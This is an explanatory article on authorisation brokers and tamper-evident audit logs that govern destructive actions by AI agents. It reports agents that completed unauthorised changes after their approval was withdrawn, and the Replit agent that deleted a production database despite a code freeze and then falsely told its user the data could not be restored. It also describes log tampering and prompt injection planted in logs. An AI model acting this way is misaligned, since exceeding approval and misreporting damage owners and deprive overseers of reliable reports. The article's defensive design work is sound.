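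In 12,000 test runs, Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the processes at twelve different points. No action happened twice when the service was idempotent, but duplicates occurred when the service ignored the key, because the broker alone cannot determine whether a call with no reply took effect. A second version of their system, which kept the details on the server and sent the executor only a reference, worked equally well, so the protection comes from the durable record, not the form of the token. This protection adds only about 0.9 milliseconds of delay on average.

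Repeating a deletion isn't always safe, because the storage service in the example keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, during which they can be restored. If the reply to a deletion is lost and an administrator restores the volume before the broker retries, the retry deletes it again. If the service doesn't store idempotency keys, the broker should look the volume up before retrying. If the volume exists, the broker can't always tell whether the first call failed or someone restored the volume, so it should ask for a new approval.

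A repeated request has new times and therefore a new digest, so the broker has to detect repeats by comparing the operation and the volume's permanent identifier. If a new request matches one whose outcome is still unclear, the broker should return the earlier request's status instead of sending the approver another card. When one card covers seven volumes, the broker needs a separate record for each, so that the records show which deletions remain after a crash.

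### Five conditions from one justification

Santos-Grueiro's proposal, commit-time authorization, combines these checks and places them at the moment when the service makes the change permanent. At that moment, five conditions must hold:

| Condition | Meaning | Example for vol-81 |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone approved this exact action, and the approval is still valid | The production team hasn't withdrawn its approval |
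| Current facts | The facts behind the approval still hold | Only staging uses the volume |
| Finished dependencies | Earlier steps that the action relies on are complete | A final backup has finished |
| Exact match | The action about to run is the approved one | It deletes vol-81 and nothing else |
| Allowed path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the task behind the action | User-17's clean-up task is still active |

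Different systems track these facts. The broker tracks the approval, the storage service tracks the attachments, and the orchestrator tracks the task. A program that queries each system separately can make the wrong decision even if all three results are correct.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 for a change to the ticket while it is at version 7. After the ticket moves to version 8, someone gives approval 4 for the change at that version and later withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

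| | Still valid? | Matches the ticket's current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, given for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, withdrawn | Yes, given for version 8 |

A program that checks each condition separately finds a valid approval (number 3) and a justification that matches the current version (number 4), so it allows the change. But nobody currently approves of changing version 8, because whoever gave approval 3 hadn't seen that version and whoever gave approval 4 later changed their mind.

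The mistake is in the order of the logic. If J is a justification and i is one of the conditions, the correct rule is

∃J ∀i: J meets condition i,

so a single justification has to meet every condition. The faulty program checks

∀i ∃J: J meets condition i,

which lets a different justification meet each one. To prevent this, every piece of evidence names the justification it belongs to, and the program rejects a mixture. If a third person had approved version 8 and not withdrawn it, that approval would be enough on its own, and the old ones would do no harm.

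In a test with LangChain, a checker without this rule accepted a mixed justification that the full checker refused. Santos-Grueiro constructed the case, and none of the 17 advisories describes one like it. The risk will probably grow when several people can approve the same action. A broker largely avoids this risk if it stores each approval with the complete request record.

### Making the last check part of the change

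A recheck just before the action narrows the gap between check and use, but doesn't close it. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, an approval service and a ticket service ran separately. A program that rechecked both before writing stopped changes whose approval was already gone, but let through every change whose approval disappeared between the recheck and the write. Checking only the ticket's version as part of the write was no better, because withdrawing an approval doesn't change the ticket.

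Both checks therefore have to be in the same atomic operation as the change. This is simple if one service holds the approval and the data. If two services hold them, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation:

1. The approval service confirms that the approval is valid and issues a reservation. It names the exact action and the version of the target, works once and expires soon.
2. The service that holds the data checks the reservation, marks it as used and makes the change, all in one transaction.

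If someone withdraws the approval after the first step, the reservation stays valid until it expires, so the approver can't stop the action during that short time. This is a drawback of keeping the services separate. But if the lifetime is very short, the reservation may expire before it is used. In a busy test on one desktop computer, this happened to almost every reservation with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds. A few seconds would be reasonable for a deletion that a person has approved.

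CommitGate, the program that selects a complete justification, made the initial check 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds slower than a simpler checker did. The whole process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than one on average. Both programs used reservations, so the smaller figures exclude the time reservations take. The total is safer to use for planning, and it is negligible compared with the minutes spent waiting for an approver.

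Santos-Grueiro also used a proof checker to verify that every change in a model of the system has a complete justification. The proof assumes that the systems supplying the facts don't falsify them, that no change bypasses the check and that the policy lists every relevant fact. If the policy for vol-81 omitted attachments, the deletion would still go through with a complete justification.

### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

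These checks would matter less if agents reliably noticed changes and stopped by themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using five models on 18 tasks that changed records in small services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent had begun to prepare or write the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions.

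Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, received a notice with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change when no check outside the model prevented it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
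| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider's filter refused some requests.

The first column overstates the agents' fault, because some of the changes were invisible to them. But their ordinary reading tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and the four models with complete results still made 8 to 13 unauthorised changes in those 14 cases. A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the others did so in fewer than half of theirs.

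The notices worked very well for three of the five models, but a broker can't rely on them because an owner may withdraw an approval after the agent last checks. Most of Qwen's failures in the notice runs happened this way, since it sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. A broker should still send notices because they prevent pointless requests.

Santos-Grueiro ran a second experiment with OpenHands, a coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each fixed two old bugs in a Python library, twice under each set of conditions, and then published the result. In some runs, the owner withdrew the approval for production after the agent had read it. A service that checked only the version of the code still published to production in all 12 of these runs. A service that also checked the approval published to production in none of its 12,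 and it let through all 12 publications whose approval was still valid.

The difference between 12 and none was certain in advance, because the second service applies the rule that defines an unauthorised publication. But the experiment also showed that judging the agents by their finished work would not have revealed the problem, because all the code passed its tests, including the code in the 12 unauthorised publications. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for agents, all five models changed customer records after losing permission, and the official scorer counted these changes as successes. Qwen made such changes in one of its three runs, and the other models did so in all three.

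### What agents do after a refusal

A refusal is useful only if the agent responds sensibly. In the OpenHands runs where the service unexpectedly refused to publish to production, the three models published to staging instead in 11 of 12 cases and stopped in the other. They had separate approval for staging, and their instructions named it as the alternative. This is good evidence that these models follow a stated fallback, but it doesn't show what they would do without one. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

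In the service tasks, each model had 42 protected runs in which there was a permitted way to continue, such as completing an unfinished step. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 runs, Claude Fable 5 in 29, Gemma in 27, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in 9. Claude Fable 5 found it in every run that its provider didn't refuse.

The models did better in a LangChain test where someone had changed the ticket before the write. After the refusal, the four larger models first read the ticket's current state in all 20 runs. They then made 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones. Qwen, the smallest model, was more likely to send the same change again.

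Explaining a refusal can help agents complete tasks safely. Xu and colleagues gave agents 100 tasks that included an attack. The agents safely completed 9 after a plain refusal, 37 when the refusal included structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the stated reason to plan again. The UT Austin slides recommend that a blocked action return the reason, the state the program observed, and a proposed next request that the program hasn't executed.

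For vol-81, the broker could reply: "Refused. Production attached this volume at 10:03. Continue with the other volumes." The agent then knows which condition failed and what it may still do. The broker shouldn't prepare a new card for vol-81 unless someone asks for it, because the reason for deleting the volume no longer applies.

### The last second before the deletion

At 10:04 the broker finds that production uses vol-81 and refuses the deletion. If the rollback had happened after the broker's lookup but before the storage service received the deletion, the lookup would have shown only staging. The storage service therefore has to make the final check.

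The storage service could keep a counter for each volume that goes up whenever a machine attaches or detaches it. If the counter was at 12 at the broker's last lookup, the broker sends the instruction "delete vol-81 if the counter is still 12". The service checks the counter and deletes the volume in one atomic step. If the rollback arrives first, the counter is at 13 and the service refuses the deletion.

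The counter should cover only changes that matter to the decision. The LangChain tests tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field nobody had read caused three or four needless refusals for each model. If every write to a volume raised the counter, the broker could hardly ever delete a volume that staging still used.

Many providers won't offer such conditional deletion. The broker may be able to lock the volume against new attachments, look it up again and then delete it. If the provider has no lock either, the broker can only keep the time between lookup and deletion as short as possible.

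The production team also needs to know that it can withdraw an approval only until the broker marks it as consumed. After that, the deletion may already be under way, so the approval page should tell the team whether its withdrawal came in time.

Sometimes the deletion arrives a second before the rollback. Every condition held when the storage service deleted vol-81, so no check could have blocked the deletion. The rollback then fails because the volume is gone, and production stays down until an administrator restores the volume, which is possible within the 48-hour period.

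## Keeping an audit log

When production is down and vol-81 is gone, people need to know who asked for the deletion, who approved it and what they knew at the time. Asking the agent is the quickest way to find out, but its answer may be wrong. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, discovered this in July 2025 while building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a development platform.

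### The Replit deletion

By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. He hadn't realised that the test version of the app used the same database as the live one.

The agent then gave three accounts of the damage. 80 Level, a news site, quotes the first two, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports the third.

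1. The database "appears empty", so something must have cleared it since Lemkin's last session.
2. The agent had run a database command without permission, because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty.
3. Nobody could restore the data, because the agent had destroyed every version of the database.

The third account was false, because Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The second became famous as a confession, and Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. But the confession doesn't explain the loss. If the agent ran the command because the database already looked empty, something else may have emptied it earlier, or the agent may have misread a query. A list of commands with their times and effects would have shown which of these happened.

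SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but the same article mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, so it may have guessed. Either way, Lemkin nearly gave up on data that he could restore. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. To do that, he would need a record that the agent hadn't written.

### What each entry holds

The broker can keep such a record because every destructive request passes through it. For the variation in which a rollback stops the approved deletion of vol-81, the log would contain the following (the policy version and the approver's name are invented):

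| Field | Content for vol-81 |
|---|---|
| Requester and delegation chain | storage-cleanup, started by the orchestrator for user-17 |
| Request record and digest | Delete vol-81, used by staging, with the SHA-256 digest |
| Policy version | Version 14, with a hash of its text |
| What the approver saw | The full approval card, as displayed |
| Decision | Approved at 10:02 by user-32 of the production team |
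| Execution result | Not executed, because production uses vol-81 |

The delegation chain shows whose authority the agent was using. Dantuluri and Sundi require this for every privileged action, and their broker logs the chain with each tool call. The policy version lets an investigator apply the rules that were in force when the agent acted, even if someone has changed them since.

The broker has to store the card separately from the request record, because a correct record doesn't prove that the approver saw everything in it. A fault in the approval page could have hidden the warning about production. The broker should also log whether the approver opened the agent's explanation, since it may have influenced the decision.

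*Auditable Agents* (2026) treats "allow", "block", "pending" and "approval" as separate states, so the log covers more than successful actions. An investigator can then see, for example, that an agent asked four times before someone approved. Many existing logs lack this information. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study in which Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing agent logs through a monitoring program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because the logs didn't show whether anyone had approved a risky action.

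### The order of writing

A broker that writes a single entry at the end leaves no trace if it crashes halfway. It should write as it goes:

1. When the request arrives, the broker logs the requester, the request record and the digest.
2. After the decision, it logs the policy version, the card and the answer.
3. Just before the deletion, it logs that it is about to delete vol-81 and waits until the log store confirms that it has saved the entry.
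4. It deletes the volume.
5. It logs the result, with the storage service's own identifier for the operation.

If the broker crashes after the third step, the log contains a start entry but no result, and the restarted broker can use that entry to identify which volume to look up. Shah and Kathrotia's software also logs each change before applying it.

If the broker can't write the third entry, it refuses the deletion. It does the final lookup and writes this entry before marking the approval as consumed. A logging failure after the deletion is harder to handle because the broker can no longer refuse. It can save the result on its own disk, retry the write, and issue no further grants until the result is in the log.

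This rule means that if the log runs out of space, every deletion is blocked. An agent stuck in a loop could fill the log with requests, and Shah and Kathrotia list flooding among the problems they haven't solved. Limiting requests and reserving log space for approved actions both help. It must still be possible to stop an agent when the log is down.

### A hash chain with three entries

Anyone who can edit the log can change the story afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

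hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is entry number i in canonical form, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, uses this kind of chain for each decision to accept an action, reject it or ask for approval. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation service for agents, also numbers the entries so its checking program can tell a missing entry from an altered one.

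Suppose someone later changes the second entry for vol-81 to name user-33 as the approver. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original content | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user-17's agent asks to delete vol-81 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | user-32 approves | a940 | 3fd2 |
| 3 | The broker refuses, because production uses vol-81 | 58b7 | e06c |

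The second hash no longer matches the stored one. If the forger replaces a940 with 3fd2, the third hash stops matching, because it depends on the second. So the forger has to recompute every hash from the changed entry onwards.

Rewriting the whole log takes a computer a fraction of a second and produces a valid chain, so a hash chain alone can't reveal a full rewrite. It also can't reveal that entries are missing from the end. If someone removes the third and last entry, the first two still form a valid chain, and the log appears to show an approved deletion that nobody stopped. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, describes both weaknesses in its own log, which is under the same administrative control as the program that checks it.

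The first fix is to store the log separately from the broker. The broker's account can add entries but not change or delete them, and the log store has different administrators. Someone who takes over the broker can then write false entries from then on but can't alter earlier ones.

The second repair is to send the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the company's control. For vol-81, those would be 58b7 and 3. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash, and a shortened one would have only two entries. *aiAuthZ* suggests keeping the hash in cloud storage that is locked against changes, or in a transparency log, which is a public list that allows only additions.

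*AuthGuard-R* points out that the time between publications determines how much recent history can disappear unnoticed. With hourly publication, a forger at 10:50 can still rewrite everything since 10:00. A busy web service might have to accept this, but a broker that handles a few deletions an hour can publish after each one.

### Shared keys and signatures

The third repair is to use a key, so that someone with write access to the log cannot recompute the chain without the key. The broker can use a keyed hash such as HMAC, where the writer and the checker share a secret, or a digital signature.

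| | Keyed hash (HMAC) | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| Key for writing | Shared secret | Private key |
| Key for checking | The same secret | Public key |
| Who could forge an entry | Anyone who can check one | Only the holder of the private key |

The difference between a keyed hash and a signature matters when an outsider wants to check the log. Suppose a customer has lost data and doubts the company's account. With a keyed hash, the company would have to give the customer the secret key, and either side could then forge entries. With signatures, the company gives the customer the public key, which can check entries but can't create them. A keyed hash is enough if only the broker does the checking, as with the tokens in Dantuluri and Sundi's broker.

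Signatures don't protect the customer from the company, which holds the private key and could sign a new version of the whole log. Only a hash published earlier would expose this, so a log meant for outsiders needs both signatures and published hashes. The private key should be kept in separate hardware that signs entries without releasing the key.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that combines hash chaining with hashes published on a blockchain. Shah and Kathrotia report that the log detected edited, deleted and reordered entries in tests with synthetic data, and that logging an action took about 48 microseconds. A blockchain seems unnecessary for a storage broker, since having a customer or an auditor keep the latest hash provides the same protection.

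### AEGIS

Shah and Kathrotia also describe a system that combines a signed log with checks before each action. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents such a system as a firewall for tool calls. A small program inside the agent's software intercepts each call and sends it to a gateway. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack, and applies the company's policy. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides. AEGIS signs each record and links it to the previous one by hash.

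In tests, AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks and 6 of 500 harmless calls, all 6 of them database queries that contained an "OR" condition. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which shows that checking every call is fast enough. The results are weaker evidence of safety, because Yuan and colleagues assembled the 48 attacks from documented techniques, the same ones the patterns look for. They concede that AEGIS may miss new variants, and a request to delete vol-81 contains no suspicious text. AEGIS also intercepts calls on the agent's side, so a call made by another route is neither checked nor logged.

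None of these tests involved tampering with the log. *Auditable Agents* nevertheless gives AEGIS its highest grade for the integrity of evidence because the system signs and chains its records. But the code in Yuan and colleagues' paper computes the hash from the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, leaving out the decision. If the released software does the same, someone could change "block" to "allow" and the chain and signature would still be valid. The paper's text says that changing any entry breaks the chain, so the printed code may be incomplete.

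A broker's builders can easily test for this fault by copying the log, changing one field at a time, and confirming that the check fails after each change.

### What a log of tool calls leaves out

A broker's log shows what an agent requested, but often not why. In a long task, the orchestrator shortens the earlier conversation to make room for new text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which programs that do this kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. User-17 may have asked to remove staging volumes "that nobody uses", and the orchestrator may have dropped those three words before the agent chose vol-81. The broker's log would record the request correctly, but it wouldn't show that the missing words led to it.

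Shah and Kathrotia propose that the orchestrator write a record whenever information moves. This includes shortening the conversation, saving to memory, passing a task to a sub-agent and returning to an earlier state. They tested the idea on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% |
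| Standard tracing software | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Records of every transfer | 98.3% | 0.0% |

The contrast is partly a result of the design, because most of the six fault types occur at the transfers that the new records cover, and a log of tool calls was bound to miss those. Shah and Kathrotia also assume that nobody has tampered with the orchestrator, and they haven't tried the system in live use. But the test supports keeping both kinds of log. The broker can include the session's identifier in each entry so that an investigator can find the matching part of the orchestrator's log. That log is weaker evidence because the broker doesn't control the orchestrator.

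### Comparing the log with the storage service

A hash chain or signature cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that omitting an action changes neither the signed entries nor the published hash, so both remain valid. It cites a test with 28 omissions and false entries in an orchestrator's log. The orchestrator's own hash chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the orchestrator revealed all 28.

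The storage service keeps its own list of deleted volumes, independently of the broker. Comparing that list with the broker's log is called reconciliation. Suppose the company's first reconciliation covers the past month, and the storage service lists 212 deletions while the broker's log lists 209. Three deletions either bypassed the broker or went unrecorded.

Strictly, the difference shows only that there were at least three. If one of the broker's 209 deletions never happened, only 208 match and four are unexplained. The engineer therefore has to match the deletions one by one, using the storage service's identifier for each operation. Suppose all 209 match. The other three, again invented, could turn out as follows:

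| Volume | What the engineer finds | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| vol-112 | Two people used the emergency account while the broker was down | Adds an entry that refers to the alert and the review |
| vol-140 | A deployment script used its own token | Revokes the token and looks for others like it |
| vol-163 | The broker's log has a start but no result | Adds the result and fixes the fault |

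In each case the company adds a new entry rather than changing an old one, which would break the chain. The vol-140 case is the most serious because it means something other than the broker has deletion rights. A search for stray credentials can miss a token with those rights, but once someone uses it to delete a volume, the reconciliation finds the deletion.

The company should repeat the comparison every day, so that it would find a deletion like that of vol-140 within 48 hours, while an administrator can still restore the volume. A monthly comparison would usually find the deletion after the data was gone. Both lists need to use the same time zone and the same definition of when a deletion happens, because the storage service may record either the time of the request or the time of the final removal two days later.

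A match between the lists is weaker evidence than a mismatch. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that one genuine deletion without a grant proves a violation if the list of grants is complete. To show that there was no violation, the company needs an independent record in which every deletion would appear. The broker and the agent therefore must not be able to edit the storage service's list, and whoever runs the broker should not be the one comparing the lists.

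### Secrets and personal data

A log that nobody can change is a bad place for a password or a customer's address. The broker's own fields rarely contain either, because they are mostly identifiers and the broker doesn't need to log the storage key. But the agent's explanation can include anything the agent has read. AEGIS looks for 11 types of sensitive data, such as e-mail addresses, card numbers and access tokens, and its code can replace them with a marker. This kind of search misses any secret in a format it isn't designed to detect.

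Keeping the explanation out of the chain is safer. The broker can encrypt it, store it elsewhere with restricted access, and put only a hash of it in the entry. An ordinary hash isn't always enough, because someone who suspects the text is a phone number can hash every possible number and compare the results. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for sensitive identifiers, which prevent this as long as the key stays secret.

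This arrangement also allows personal data to be erased without breaking the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash of each entry covers a digest of the content but not the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the service removes the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and adds an entry recording the removal. The chain stays valid because no hashed field has changed. Anyone can still see that a request existed and how it ended, but not the text that came with it.

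### Text that later readers may obey

The agent's text can also mislead whoever reads the log later, especially if the reader is another model. If a company asks a model to summarise the week's refusals or investigate an outage, text planted in the log can cause a prompt injection days or weeks after the original request. Shah and Kathrotia cite work by Pasquini and colleagues in which false entries in monitoring data led agents that run servers to compromise their own systems. Cleaning the data according to its structure blocked these attacks without affecting normal performance.

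A broker can do something similar by keeping everything a model has written in a separate field and omitting that field when it gives the log to a model. Volume names and labels belong in that field too if an agent can edit them. The canonical format encodes line breaks, so text within one entry can't pass for a second entry. A model that has to read the free text, for example to investigate a suspected injection, should have no tools that change anything. People should see the text under the same "untrusted" label as on the approval card.

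### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Some companies will also have a legal duty to keep logs. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers of these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

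These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
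- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law covers

An agent that only cleans up storage is probably not a high-risk system, though the duties could apply if it is part of one, such as a system for selecting job applicants. Even then, the Act requires less than a good broker's log provides. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering.

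The legal minimum of six months may also be too short. If people open some records only once a year, they may not notice a wrong deletion until the log entry that explains it is gone. The company should keep entries about deletions for longer than its least-used records normally go unopened.
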